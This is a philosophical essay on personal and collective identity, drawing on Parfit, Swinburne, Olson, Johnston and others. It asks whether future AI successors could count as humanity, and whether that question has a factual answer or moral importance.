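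We might also ask whether the AI teachers who speak of "our ancestors in ancient Egypt" would go on teaching that history if nothing rewarded them for it, or if it got in the way of something else they wanted. If holding a value only means being disposed to act in certain ways, such tests could show whether the teachers hold human values. If it also involves caring, and only a conscious being can care, we can't know whether they do until we know whether they are conscious.

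An upload would be a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, a newsletter, reports an announcement in early 2026 that the company Eon Systems had put an emulation of a fly's brain into a virtual environment and observed several behaviours. That is a long way from emulating a human, and nobody knows whether engineers will ever do that, how much of the person's memory and character the emulation would keep, or whether it would have experiences. On Parfit's view, once we knew all this, asking whether the upload was really that person would be an empty question about how to describe what happened. But the answers to the factual questions could change the history of the succession a great deal, because some of the AIs at the last stage might remember living as humans.

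How the change came about is also a matter of fact. People might have chosen it after a long debate, AIs might have talked them into it, or nobody might have decided anything. Whether anyone killed the last human beings is another such fact, with obvious moral importance. Even a harmless detail can change the continuity facts. An AI might have learned Welsh from a human family, or from recordings two centuries after the last human speaker died. A visitor who heard it speak could not tell which, but the language passed directly from one speaker to another only in the first case.

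The table sorts some of the questions that people may have in mind when they ask about AI successors.

| Question | Open or empty? | What we would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Will any human beings still be alive? | Open | Future births and deaths |
| Do any of the successors feel pain? | Open, unless consciousness just consists in facts about how they work and we know those facts | How they work, and probably which theory of consciousness is true |
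| Would they preserve human art if nobody rewarded them for it? | Open | How they would act in other circumstances |
| Did people agree to the change? | Open | What people knew and decided |
| Does an upload have a person's memories, and any experiences? | Open | What the emulation preserves, and whether it is conscious |
| Is the upload that same person? | Empty once we know the rest, on Parfit's view | Nothing more |
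| Is a population of half humans and half AIs humanity? | Empty once we know the rest | Nothing more |
| Did humanity end when the last human being died? | Empty once we know the rest | Nothing more |

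## Do some theories of identity leave a fact still to be found?

The argument that nothing more remains to be found assumes reductionism about humanity. Several theories of identity seem to challenge the argument by giving firm answers where Parfit saw only a choice of words, but a firm answer need not be a further fact. The test is whether two histories with the same bodies, experiences, machines and conversations could differ in whether the AI successors are still humanity. If a theory allows that difference, it treats the answer as a further fact. If it doesn't, someone who knew everything else would have nothing left to find out about what happened.

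### Animals

Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism. Sauchelli distinguishes two versions. On the first, we are essentially living organisms, so we stop existing when we die. On the second, we are simply organisms, and a corpse may still be one of us.

The best-known argument for animalism, as Eric Olson (2015) explains it in *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*, starts with the animal sitting in your chair. This animal has your brain and seems to think whatever you think. If you are not the animal, two thinkers are having your thoughts, and you have no way to tell which of them you are. It is simpler to conclude that you are the animal.

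Brain transplants make animalism harder to accept. Suppose surgeons put your brain into Olson's head. The person who wakes up remembers your life and believes he is you. According to animalism, he is wrong, because he is still Olson, just as he would be if he had received your liver. On this view, you are the body left without a brain. Most people find it more plausible that you would go with your brain. Parfit agreed, and later argued that each of us is only the part of a human being that does the thinking.

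If animalism is true, no AI without a biological body can be one of us. But a strict animalist who ties "us" to *Homo sapiens* would also exclude some of our possible biological descendants. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage leads our descendants to develop inherited traits that biologists would rightly treat as marks of a new species. These descendants still speak some of our languages, appreciate our art and improve on our technology. Many people who worry about human extinction wouldn't call this extinction. Sauchelli therefore defines a wider property, H, which belongs to *Homo sapiens* and to any other biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. The proper relation would include evolutionary descent, and perhaps keeping traits such as language, tool use and walking on two legs.

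A future human species could have H, but the AIs at stage 5 of the five-stage case could not, even if they remembered Egypt. Sauchelli has doubts about using H to define what we are, partly because an open-ended "either this or something related to it" seems an odd basis for anyone's nature. He also describes people who survive a poisoned environment by replacing everything except their upper brains with artificial parts, and who might later return to biological bodies. An animalist who relied on H would have to call the replacement our extinction, and Sauchelli suspects that few others would.

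So an animalist can give a firm "no" at stage 5. Whether the AIs have H isn't a further fact, because two histories that match in every cell and every machine contain exactly the same organisms with H. Anyone who knows that the AIs run on chips and that no organism gave birth to them can work out that they lack H.

An animalist could object that animalism is a claim about what we are, and that an observer who has never considered it is missing a truth. Parfit allowed for this by requiring her to have no false beliefs about what persons are. But if animalism is true, it is presumably true of creatures like us in every possible history. She may need philosophy to discover it, but she won't learn from it which of two courses of events took place. Parfit therefore counted people who say that persons just are bodies as reductionists. He added that whether someone still has the same body can be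 a merely verbal question, for instance after surgeons have replaced half of its cells.

### Is humanity a natural kind?

Parfit conceded, with his example of the unknown animal, that answers about identity can depend on science nobody has done yet. He thought the same could be true of some imaginable cases involving persons, if we identify persons with human beings and regard human beings as a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whether or not anyone has a word for it. He set the point aside because surgeons or machines intervene in all his own cases, so no fact about natural development could be relevant.

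Replacing people with AIs is also artificial. Someone might still say that a tool-making species naturally develops by building machines, and that AIs are to humanity what the butterfly is to the caterpillar. Biologists know that the butterfly is the same animal because they have watched countless caterpillars go through the same inherited process, but we have no other humanities to compare ours with. If astronomers found the remains of a thousand civilisations, and in every one intelligent animals had given way to machines in the same way, they might argue that civilisations are a natural kind with a life cycle and that the machines are the adult form. An observer who knew only Earth's history would then have missed something relevant. But nobody has evidence like this, and once the observer had it too, the question would again be empty.

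The species *Homo sapiens* is a more familiar candidate for a natural kind. If that is what "humanity" means, perhaps biologists could discover what membership of a species consists in. In *A Matter of Individuality*, David Hull (1978) noted that people had traditionally treated species as classes, which are not restricted to a particular place or time. He argued that species can play their part in evolution only if they are individuals, which begin somewhere and have a history. The Evolving Thoughts blog post *what is an individual* contrasts species with gold. An atom with the right atomic number is gold whether it comes from Earth or Andromeda, but creatures on another planet who were biologically identical to us would not be *Homo sapiens*.

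Brigandt writes in *Biological Species* that Hull's kind of view is still dominant, at least among biologists. Devitt (2018), in *Historical biological essentialism*, describes a similar consensus in the philosophy of biology, that an organism belongs to its species because of its relations and history, not anything inside it. There are influential arguments on the other side. Some philosophers treat a species as a kind whose members share a cluster of properties that tend to occur together for some underlying reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the nature of species as a question on which philosophers disagree.

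If Hull is right, the answer is also a firm "no", because the population at stage 5 didn't descend from human beings by reproduction and so is not *Homo sapiens*, however closely its members resemble us. But descent is a causal link, and the continuity facts already include who built each AI and who gave birth to whom.

When Hull called a species an "individual," he meant that it is a particular thing with a place and a date, like France or Parfit's club. A species can be an individual in this sense even if its existence just consists in organisms and their lines of descent, so Hull's word doesn't imply that a species has an existence of its own.

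Brigandt mentions recent work on how species persist over time in light of efforts to bring extinct ones back. We can suppose that a century after the last human dies, AIs build human DNA from a stored record and grow a thousand children in artificial wombs. Either *Homo sapiens* has returned, or there is now a second species exactly like the first. People who think of species as clusters of properties will probably say it has returned. On Hull's view, the answer depends on whether copying a genome from a record counts as descent. The AIs know how they made the children, so in choosing between these answers they are only choosing a description, like the members of the restarted club.

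*Consilience Historicity and the Species Problem* (2019) gives some reason to doubt that biologists will one day discover the correct standard. It defends Hull's central claim that species are historical entities, but argues that "species" is not itself a natural category, even though biologists have good reason to keep using the word. If that is right, there may be no single standard to discover.

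### Minds

Other philosophers think that we are minds or selves, and that our organisms merely support us. In a case like that of Parfit's unconscious brother, it seems to them that the organism still exists but the person does not, so the person can't have been the organism. Sauchelli calls this group of theories the psychological approach. They differ over which mental states matter, how many connections someone needs from one day to the next, and whether those states have to form something like a story. Parfit's view is one of them.

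Whether an AI could be one of us then depends on what mental states are. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it does. Pain, roughly, is the state that injuries cause and that makes us pull away, complain and want relief. Neurons play that role in human beings, but if circuits played it in an AI, the AI would be in pain. If the same holds for consciousness, memory, intentions and whatever else our existence depends on, AIs with those states may count as some of us, perhaps as what Sauchelli calls "our exceptionally gifted brethren". He imagines AIs who tried and failed to save human beings from an environmental catastrophe. On this view, some of us might still exist in a world that contained only those AIs.

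The psychological approach also reverses some conclusions about human beings. If our survival depends on continuity of memory, an event that erased everyone's memories might end us even though every human body stayed healthy.

The functionalist version does not require any connection to Earth, so conscious beings on a distant planet, with memories and plans, would presumably count as "some of us". We could then survive the end of life on Earth without anyone here having done anything. A functionalist could avoid this by requiring that members of "us" descend from human beings or have learned from them, but the answer would then depend on links that the observer already knows. Being one of us also does not make an AI the same person as anyone who lived before. Every AI at stage 5 could be one of us even if every human being had died and none had survived as an AI.

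Sauchelli doubts that AIs, at least current ones, are some of us. He isn't yet convinced that the laws of nature allow digital or other non-biological systems to have the kind of consciousness he thinks characterises us. If minds like ours need living tissue, he suggests replacing H with H*, a property that also covers anything with a biological nervous system that supports the right mental structures. An AI grown from nerve cells might then be one of us, but one that ran on chips would not. He adds that AIs outside the group could still deserve moral concern, as some animals do.

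A functionalist and a doubter such as Sauchelli have a real disagreement about what, if anything, a machine experiences when it cries out, and the evidence so far doesn't settle it. But they disagree about experience, not identity. Once the observer knows what every AI feels, remembers and intends, and how it came to do so, a psychological theory of identity leaves no further fact to find, because it gives the same answer for any two histories that share those facts.

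### Souls

According to Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion, there would be more to know. *Summary of Are We Bodies or Souls?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, presents his position with an extract from his 2019 book. He holds that a human being has a body and a soul, that the soul is the essential part, and that a person tomorrow is the same person as someone today if and only if they have the same soul. Philosophers call this a simple view of personal identity, whereas complex views analyse identity as having enough of the same body, brain, memory or character.

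Swinburne has two objections to complex views. First, any precise version will be arbitrary, since nobody can say why survival should require 55 per cent of a brain and not 54. Second, if the required share is less than half, two later people could both meet it, although they can't both be the original person. A defender can reply that in such cases it is neither true nor false that the person has survived, as we might say of a table after a carpenter has replaced three of its legs.

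Swinburne answers with a story about a mad surgeon who plans to transplant Alexandra's upper brain into two other captives, Alex and Sandra, giving each of them one half in place of their own upper brain. The surgeon will then kill one of the two people who wake up, and he lets Alexandra choose in advance which one. If there is no truth about whether she survives as either of them, her choice makes no difference to her survival. Swinburne thinks there surely could be such a truth, just as there is a truth about whether someone survives a kidney transplant.

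William Hasker is a dualist who agrees with Swinburne that there are mental substances distinct from physical ones, but in *Swinburne's Are We Bodies or Souls?* (2021) he finds this argument unconvincing. Swinburne's opponents deny the claim that "Surely there is a truth", so Hasker calls repeating it "persuasion, not argument". With a kidney transplant, the doubt is whether the patient's organs will go on working, and Alexandra has no doubts of that kind. Hasker imagines Tubby, an intelligent creature shaped like a rugby ball who expects to split in two around the middle. Tubby would be sorry to hear that one of his successors was going to die, but he would think of his life as continuing in the other, and it would make no real difference to him which one died. Hasker sees nothing incoherent in Alexandra thinking about her own future in the same way.

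He also points out that the soul view raises odd questions about Alexandra's case. If her soul goes to Sandra, why is Alex conscious at all, and why does Alex seem to remember Alexandra's life when the soul in Alex never lived it?

### A pain that is wholly mine

Swinburne's argument from experience is harder to answer. He adds that after the operation Alex will win a million dollars, while kidnappers will torture Sandra. If Alexandra partly survives as each of them, she should expect a future that is partly pleasant and partly horrible. But nobody will have such a future, because Alex's will be entirely pleasant, Sandra's will be entirely horrible, and neither will be aware of what the other feels. A table can partly survive because some of its parts can end up in another table, but a person's parts don't have experiences. When I see a flash and hear a bang together, one subject is aware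 of both. Swinburne concludes that partial survival makes no sense for persons, and that any future pain must be either wholly mine or not mine at all.

Parfit agreed that we cannot make sense of a future pain being partly mine, and said he had never meant to suggest it. But it doesn't follow that the pain must be either mine or someone else's. On his view, there will be a person in pain who has some amount of my brain and some number of my memories, and who feels all of the pain. Where those links hold to an intermediate degree, the question "Will that pain be mine?" may have no answer, not even "partly". It seems bound to have one only if I already assume that my existence is a further fact, which is always either present or absent.

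Swinburne accepts that on his view there is an exact point in Parfit's spectrum of operations where replacing one more neuron produces a different person. Parfit found that hard to believe. Swinburne replies that it is at least comprehensible, and that small causes can have enormous effects, as when a butterfly's wingbeat leads to a hurricane. But no experiment could reveal the point in Parfit's spectrum where a different person appears, so that effect, unlike a hurricane, could not be observed.

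Swinburne's theory implies a further fact about identity. Two histories could match in every neuron and every apparent memory, yet the person who wakes up could be Alexandra in one and somebody else in the other. Parfit allowed that such a theory might have been true but thought the evidence was against it.

### Weir's dilemma

Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, face problems under both views of identity. Many want to leave their biological brains behind by uploading their minds to computers or replacing their neurons with circuits a few at a time. Ralph Stefan Weir argues in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) that they rely on one theory to explain why this would be desirable and another to explain why it would work.

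Transhumanists say that uploading is desirable because you would escape death and enjoy a far better life. This appeals to your strong interest in your own survival, which Weir, following Parfit, thinks makes sense only if personal identity is a further fact. They also say that uploading would work because a person is a pattern of memories, values and dispositions, which the machine would preserve. But if that is all a person is, Parfit's arguments suggest that you should care much less whether the upload is you. Some philosophers reply that survival matters even on a reductionist view. Weir is not persuaded, but the rest of his case concerns what transhumanists could know if they kept believing in a further fact.

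Weir considers an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose that surgeons replace 1 per cent of your brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. You would surely survive, or else the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing us all without our noticing. If the surgeons repeat this until your whole brain is silicon, each step is like the first, so you would survive the last one too. Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but that this is no reason to think he could survive with a brain made of Lego. The circuits do what the neurons did and the brick doesn't, but saying that this makes the difference assumes that keeping the same functions keeps the same person. Even if someone is conscious throughout, that doesn't show that you survive, because the early experiences might be yours and the later ones those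 of an AI that had taken your place.

Weir thinks that some transhumanists misunderstand the problem when they expect a superintelligent AI to work out which procedures people would survive. If personal identity doesn't follow from any physical or psychological facts, the AI couldn't compute it from them and would need data about the movements of souls. He observes that religious believers can trust God to bring them safely into the next world, while transhumanists can rely only on engineers. Anyone who believes in the further fact would be safest changing as little as possible.

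Weir applies his argument equally to philosophers who believe in a further fact but not in souls. Like Swinburne, the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker held a simple view of personal identity, but she rejected his claim that we are souls.

### What it would take for humanity

If Swinburne is right about persons, stage 5 could happen in different ways. In one version, each of the eight billion AIs has the soul of somebody who once lived as a human being, so billions of people whom everyone had thought dead are alive. In another, the AIs have new souls and those people are not alive. The machines are the same in both versions, and so is everything they say, feel and seem to remember.

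The causal, cultural and psychological links would not show which version was true. So if there are souls, the observer could know all those links and still not know everything that happened. She would also need to know which soul is where, and she may never find out. But these are facts about individuals. Even if she learned that the first version was true, she might still wonder whether the population is humanity. One of her friends says that it is, because the same people are there. Another says that humanity was a community of human beings and ended when the last one died. The two friends agree about where every soul is, and she has nothing more to learn from either of them about what happened.

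Humanity's own survival would be a further fact only if two possible histories could be alike in every body, experience and soul, with humanity continuing in one and ending in the other. The difference might be a spirit of humanity, which could pass from human beings to AIs or vanish without changing anyone's life. Or it might be a bare fact, which no other fact explains. Parfit thought that only a separately existing entity could have an identity that was a bare fact, so on his view this second option would also require something like a spirit.

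Swinburne's reasons for believing in souls don't support either suggestion. His argument depends on there being one subject who is aware of a person's experiences together, and humanity has no such subject. If half of humanity moved to Mars and lost touch with the rest, the colonists might win a fortune while the people on Earth were tortured, and we wouldn't have to ask which of these humanity would experience. In this respect humanity is like the table, which Swinburne said could survive in part.

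Sauchelli doesn't need such an entity either. He takes "we" and "us" to refer to the sum of you, me and everyone else in the group, not to a social object beyond us, though he notes that other approaches are possible. If humanity is such a sum, whether it has members at stage 5 depends entirely on what the individuals there are like and how they are related to us.

If the members of a future population joined their minds so closely that a single subject felt everything they felt, Swinburne's argument could apply to that subject, and there might be a further fact about whether it survived. But the observer would include it in her record as one more individual, and she could know everything about it and still be unsure whether to call it humanity.

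It is hard to say what would count as evidence for a spirit of humanity. A soul would at least explain why experiences at different times belong to the same person, but there is nothing similar for a spirit of humanity to explain. To learn why humanity's languages and loyalties have lasted, we can look at what people taught their children.

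## If the question is empty, can its answer still matter?

Calling a question empty means only that someone who leaves it unanswered isn't missing any fact about what happened. It takes another argument to show that the answer doesn't matter. Someone who knew everything that had happened by stage 5 of the five-stage case might still care a great deal whether the AIs there were humanity.

Parfit had such an argument about persons:

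1. The fact that someone is the same person over time just consists in other facts, such as facts about his body and mind.
2. When a fact just consists in others, it has no rational or moral importance of its own. Only those others can matter in themselves.
3. So personal identity can't matter in itself. Only the facts that it consists in can.

The philosopher Mark Johnston, who rejects this reasoning, named it the Argument from Below, because it places importance in the lower-level facts. If it works for persons, it should work for humanity too. Then it couldn't matter in itself whether the AIs at stage 5 were humanity, though it might matter very much what they had learned from human beings, or whether they were in pain.

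The argument leaves open which of the lower-level facts matter, if any do. Parfit thought psychological continuity and connectedness are most of what matters in survival. But Ehring (2021) argues in *What Matters in Survival* that no relation to a future person gives anyone a basic reason for special concern about that person. He calls this view Survival Nihilism. He still accepts that people are generally motivated to care about their own futures and may have indirect reasons to do so.

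### The beating heart

Parfit illustrated the argument with people who are irreversibly unconscious, like the brother in hospital. If brain damage left us in that state, we would still be alive, but this would consist only in our hearts beating and our other organs working. So to decide what we would want to happen, we should ask whether it would be good, for us or anyone else, that our hearts were still beating. If it would not be, Parfit concluded, it wouldn't matter that we were still alive.

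Johnston thinks we can argue in the opposite direction. In an Argument from Above, the higher-level fact matters, so the facts that make it up matter too. In the case of the unconscious patient, the argument would be that being alive is good, so we should hope that our hearts keep beating as long as possible, even if we will never wake up.

Doctors might have to choose between these arguments. Some people ask in their living wills for their hearts to be stopped if they become irreversibly unconscious. Parfit thought we should do what they ask. Someone who argued from above could answer that these patients are alive, so stopping their hearts would be killing them, and that killing is always wrong except in self-defence.

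Parfit complained that this treats language as more important than reality. If we care about the heartbeat only because it makes "alive" the correct word, we are basing what matters on a word.

This may seem unfair, since people who want to live care about being alive, which is a fact about them, and not about whether a word applies to them. Parfit replied by comparing two questions about pain. If I ask my doctor whether a treatment will hurt, I don't know what I am going to feel. But suppose I know that I will be seasick when I cross the English Channel, and I wonder whether seasickness counts as pain. Being seasick matters, but whether we can call it pain doesn't, because I will feel just as bad either way. Parfit thought that "Will that person be me?" is like the question about seasickness when I already know everything else about that person.

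He also tried the argument on free will. Suppose we became convinced that a choice is "unfree" if we know how it was caused and "free" if we don't yet know. Whether scientists had already found the causes of a criminal's decision could hardly affect what he deserves. So, on the Argument from Below, it couldn't matter whether his choice was free in this sense. The Argument from Below is clearly better here, because someone arguing from above would have to say that the scientists' discovery matters since it makes the choice unfree.

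### A head on a brother's body

It is hard to judge whether a lower-level fact matters while we believe that it amounts to our own death. To help us judge, Parfit imagined that he was partly paralysed and that his identical twin was dying of a brain disease. When his brother's brain stopped working, surgeons could graft Parfit's head onto the rest of his brother's body. If a person goes wherever most of the body goes, as some people believe, this would kill Parfit, and the man who woke up would be his brother, who would mistakenly think he was Parfit.

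Suppose these people came to believe that Parfit would survive. They would then think of his new torso and limbs much as they think of a new kidney, so they don't believe that replacing a body below the neck matters greatly in itself. It seemed to matter only because they thought the result would be someone else. Parfit concluded that it couldn't matter greatly whether the result was someone else, and that he should accept the operation.

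A critic can accept all of this except the conclusion. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, observes that this kind of reasoning works just as well in reverse. Suppose a machine destroys a person's body on Earth and makes an exact copy on Mars. Parfit held that it doesn't matter in itself whether the traveller's memories and character continue because of his brain or because of the machine, so it can't matter whether the copy is him. Johnston once replied that the brain's role, though unimportant in itself, does matter because it is necessary for the traveller's survival. Kowalczyk thinks Parfit needs a better reason for his conclusion.

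He adds that we seem ready to argue from above in other cases. Suppose we discovered that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. A-delta fibres are similar but slightly thicker, because they are coated with myelin. We would probably conclude that it mattered whether a fibre had this coating, even though the coating seems trivial in itself.

### If everything consists of particles

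Johnston also argued that step 2 of the Argument from Below leads to absurdity. Suppose that all facts consist in facts about fundamental particles. No electron matters in itself, and neither does its path through space, so if only the lowest-level facts can matter, nothing matters. Hidalgo reports that Johnston would replace step 2 with the principle that a fact's value can exceed the sum of the values of the facts that constitute it. For example, a painting can be valuable in itself although its paint and canvas are valuable only because they make up the painting.

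Parfit accepted that step 2 is false as a general rule. He had meant it to apply only to the narrow, partly conceptual kind of "consisting in", where the higher-level fact is merely conceptual relative to the lower-level ones. Facts about people don't consist in facts about particles in that sense, so the argument gives us no reason to think that only particles could matter. The argument doesn't apply to the nerve fibres either, because nobody could discover that pain was the firing of C-fibres just by thinking about the concept of pain, so the coating can matter.

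Johnston answers that the relation between personal identity and physical or psychological continuity isn't merely conceptual, because we can't find out that reductionism is true by reflecting on our concepts. Parfit himself said that good evidence of reincarnation would have supported belief in something like a soul, and he rejected souls partly because we don't have such evidence. Johnston concludes that even the restricted version of step 2 doesn't apply to persons. Hidalgo thinks Parfit has no adequate reply.

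But Parfit required a person to have no false beliefs about what persons are, as well as knowledge of our language. Suppose that scientists establish that there are no souls, and I then learn everything about someone's body and mind. I needed evidence to get this far, but I may not need more to decide whether he is me, because the remaining question could be conceptual. So Johnston has shown that the argument needs a premise about the world, which Parfit had already accepted. Johnston can still point out that animalists and psychological theorists agree that there is a brain and a stream of experience, but disagree about which continuities make someone the same person. It is not obvious that a better grasp of the word "person" would settle this.

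### The Buddhist alternative

Hidalgo prefers a different defense of reductionism, which draws on the philosopher Mark Siderits's interpretation of Buddhist texts. Siderits distinguishes ultimate truths, which hold independently of our concepts and interests, from conventional truths, which rely on useful fictions. On this view, it is conventionally true that persons exist, but the ultimate truth is that there are only simple elements, such as particular instances of heat, redness or pain, which don't make up any whole.

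One argument for this view is that a whole can't be identical to its parts, because it is one thing and they are many. But if it is distinct from them, it seems to get all its properties from them, so we don't need to suppose it exists.

We keep a convention if it works. Hidalgo compares doctors who blame disease on germs with doctors who blame it on an imbalance of blood and bile. The first group will cure more patients, so we should adopt the germ convention, even though neither convention describes ultimate reality. Similarly, people who think of themselves as lasting persons look after their health and save for old age, which reduces suffering. Personal identity is therefore valuable only as a tool.

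Johnston's charge of nihilism doesn't apply here, because on this view no fact consists in other facts. A critic could still object that simple elements such as redness and heat don't matter either, but the simple elements also include pain, which is bad. Hidalgo adds pleasure to the elements that matter, and asks us to imagine keeping our friends, money and achievements but never enjoying anything again. Almost everyone would think that life much worse.

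This view has serious drawbacks. It implies that laptops, paintings and persons do not ultimately exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* classes such views as eliminative because they deny the existence of a wide range of ordinary objects. The view also leaves no room, at the ultimate level, for rights or for special duties to friends and family, since there is nobody to have the rights or be owed the duties. Hidalgo accepts this and says that only impersonal reasons to reduce suffering and promote happiness remain. He argues that the view escapes Johnston's objections, not that it is better overall than Parfit's.

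If we extended the view to humanity, we would count AIs as human if that convention reduced suffering, and exclude them if it didn't. We would then have a reason to prefer one answer, but no reason to care about it for its own sake. A parent who thinks she owes something to her own children in particular would have to regard that duty as part of a useful convention too. She can reach the same conclusion about humanity with fewer commitments by accepting reductionism about collectives without extending it to persons.

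### One brain, two people

Parfit had another argument against the importance of identity, which doesn't depend on step 2. Suppose surgeons destroy half of my brain and transplant the other half into a new body. If I could survive with half a brain, and could survive a transplant, I should survive this. In the division case, they transplant both halves. I am related to each of the two people who wake up just as I was to the one person in the first operation, so nothing that mattered is missing. But two people can't both be me, and since I am equally related to each, neither is. Identity therefore can't have been what mattered. Parfit compared this to a community in which every child needs a twin to develop healthily. Parents of triplets there needn't despair that their children aren't twins, because each child has two siblings.

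Parfit meant the division case to refute the view that what matters in surviving to a later time is being identical with someone alive then. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Unimportance of Being Any Future Person*, argues that the case doesn't refute this view, and offers a version that he thinks does.

Eric Olson raises a more basic objection in *Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival* (2019). He argues that Parfit's conclusions don't follow from reductionism, but depend on a much more contentious principle that Parfit never mentioned. Olson calls this principle a capacious ontology. It holds that every region of space and time that is full of matter contains a material thing with exactly the same boundaries. On this view, as in Dorr and Hawthorne's picture, many things now share your place and will end at different times.

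The head transplant case suggests why Parfit might need something like this. He said that we could describe the patient as surviving or as dying, and that the difference was only verbal. If there were just one thing in the patient's bed, it would either survive the operation or not, whatever words we used. But if there were two things, one that would end with the operation and one that wouldn't, we could use "person" for either.

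But the principle also causes trouble for the division case, as Noonan (2024) explains in *The Fission Argument for the Unimportance of Identity Cannot Be Correct*. If there are so many things in one place, then somebody who was there before the operation is still alive after it. Parfit wanted a case in which everything that matters continues although nobody survives, but here somebody does survive. The division case therefore supports at most the weaker claim that what matters is the survival of someone who shared my place, whether or not that was me. Olson expects most people to find this claim baffling and to go on caring about survival as before.

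Noonan thinks the argument fails even without the capacious ontology. A person can't go out of existence just because something happens elsewhere. When Prince John pardons the Merry Men, the number of outlaws in Sherwood Forest falls from a hundred to zero, but nothing has happened to the men. Likewise, what surgeons do with one half of a brain doesn't happen to the person who has the other half. So if someone survives the simpler operation, someone survives the double one. Anyone who denies this must treat persons like holes, which we can remove by lowering the ground around them. In *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario?*, Muñoz-Corcuera (2024) defends a conventionalist reply to Noonan.

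### Why it is easier to be generous about collectives

These objections weaken the argument about humanity much less. A collective can end because of what happens elsewhere. Suppose a club splits into two groups that never speak again. If either group had disbanded, we might have called the other one the club. Since both continue, we may say that the club has ended. Nobody needs to believe there were two clubs all along, or finds it mysterious that one group's status depends on what the other did. In this respect, a club is more like the outlaws of Sherwood Forest as a group than like any individual outlaw.

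We also accept overlapping collectives without any special theory. The same twelve people can be a choir and a committee, and the choir can break up while the committee goes on meeting. Johnston thinks that similar overlap would be a moral disaster in the case of persons. Kowalczyk describes Johnston's worry about "personites", which are like persons but exist for only part of a person's life. If I promise to meet you on the other side of a lake, I may also be making promises to many personites that will cease to exist before you get there. Kowalczyk replies that we needn't grant personites the same moral status as persons, but the puzzle is still real. It would arise for collectives only if they had moral status beyond that of their members.

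Suppose everyone alive today belongs to countless collectives, including one that will consist of human beings until the year 2200 and of ants after that. If we wanted only that some collective we now belong to go on existing, we would be satisfied even if only ants survived. Since nobody wants that, we would have to say which later members we cared about, and we could do so only by saying what they should be like and how they should be connected to us. This generous ontology therefore supports Parfit's case about humanity, even though it weakens his case about persons.

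### A painting and a goal

The Argument from Below is stronger for humanity than for persons in another way. It applies only if, given the continuity facts, whether humanity still exists is a merely conceptual question, like whether there is a copse on the hill given the facts about the trees. Johnston's answer relied on the possibility that we might have turned out to be souls, which only evidence could rule out. There is no comparable theory of humanity to test. An observer could still lack relevant evidence, perhaps about how other civilisations develop, but she could add it to her record once she had it.

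Johnston could grant this and still say that humanity has a value that its parts lack, as a painting does. He may well be right about that. But Parfit doesn't have to consider the lower-level facts one at a time. For a painting, these facts include how the paint is arranged and who arranged it, and they can matter together even if no dab of paint matters alone. Many people would prefer a portrait by Leonardo to a perfect copy, partly because Leonardo worked on it, which is a fact about what happened. Suppose restorers replaced half the paint, and two curators dispute whether it is still the same painting. If they agree about which brushstrokes are Leonardo's, it is hard to see what either would gain by winning the dispute.

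For thousands of years, people have answered one another's arguments and finished one another's cathedrals. This shared work may have a value that no single life contains. AIs might preserve that value if they continued the work with understanding, but might not if they only imitated it. Two residents at stage 5 could agree about all of this and still disagree about whether to call the population humanity, so the work's value need not depend on that name.

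The Argument from Above does better where people have adopted rules. A ball crossing a painted line doesn't matter in itself, but the players care because it is a goal. Given the rules, its being a goal also seems to be a merely conceptual fact about the ball and the line. Parfit could reply that the lower-level facts include what the players wanted and how hard they tried, and that these make the goal worth caring about. That is fair, but the rule about what counts as a goal has still helped to give them something to care about. A nation's constitution may do the same. Citizens who have risked their lives for their parliament have a reason to care which of two rival assemblies is that parliament. Humanity has no constitution, and people have never agreed on a rule about whether AIs can belong to it. If they adopted one and organised their lives around it, that could make the answer matter.

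Without such a rule, the Argument from Above would give small differences enormous importance. Parfit imagined surgeons replacing all of a patient's defective brain cells with healthy copies. They might replace a hundredth of the brain at a time, in which case the patient's brain would survive. Or they might remove all the old parts before inserting any new ones, in which case the patient would get a new brain. If we survive only when our brains do, the patient lives in the first case and dies in the second, although the same new cells end up in the same places. Parfit could not believe that the order of removals and insertions mattered this much.

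Suppose that AIs replace the eight billion human beings one at a time. If one of these steps is the end of humanity, and humanity's survival matters over and above the continuity facts, then that step has an importance that the steps just before and after it lack, although in each step one person dies and one AI takes her place. If it is instead indeterminate when humanity ends, then for a time it will be indeterminate whether this great loss has happened, even though everyone knows who is alive and what they are doing. A defender of the Argument from Above might say that the importance of humanity's survival fades gradually as the population changes. But then that importance would depend on the continuity facts, which come in degrees, and no longer on whether the population was humanity.

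Parfit's test for the head transplant case also works for humanity. A woman who believes that humanity ended with the last human being can imagine being persuaded that the AIs are humanity after all. She may still be sad that there are no human children left. In that case she cares about a fact about human beings, and the Argument from Below gives her no reason to stop caring about it. But if she finds that she no longer minds, even though the history she is thinking about is the same, then she was troubled only by how that history was described.

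## Is it reasonable to care that humanity itself continues?

A woman about to have brain surgery wants to know whether she will wake up. If a philosopher tells her that this could be an empty question, she will probably doubt the philosopher's argument. Many people feel the same way about humanity. They find the thought that it might end terrible, and no less so after hearing an argument that whether it has ended is only a choice of description.

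Parfit found this compelling in his own case and never completely got over it. To see how much of it applies to humanity, we have to separate people's concern for their own futures from their attachment to things outside themselves, such as a family, a college or a wedding ring.

### The man who stayed on Earth

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined travelling to Mars by teletransportation. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record travels by radio to Mars, where a machine builds a copy of him from new matter. Parfit called the copy his Replica. The Replica remembers having breakfast with Parfit's wife that morning and has the cut on his lip from shaving.

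Several years and many trips later, Parfit presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner records people without destroying them, but that it has damaged his heart and he will die within a few days. He talks over an intercom to his Replica, who promises to look after his family and finish the book he is writing. Parfit called this the Branch-Line Case because his life on Earth has become a short branch line, while the main line, his Replica's life, continues on Mars for another forty years.

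The Replica seems to be someone else. When Parfit pinches himself, the man on Mars feels nothing. Most of us would think the man on Earth faces something nearly as bad as ordinary death, but Parfit concluded that the man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. The Replica has his character, memories and intentions, and Parfit thought it trivial that a machine rather than a brain preserved them. If artificial eyes let blind people see as well as anyone else, nobody would reject them because they were not the normal cause of sight.

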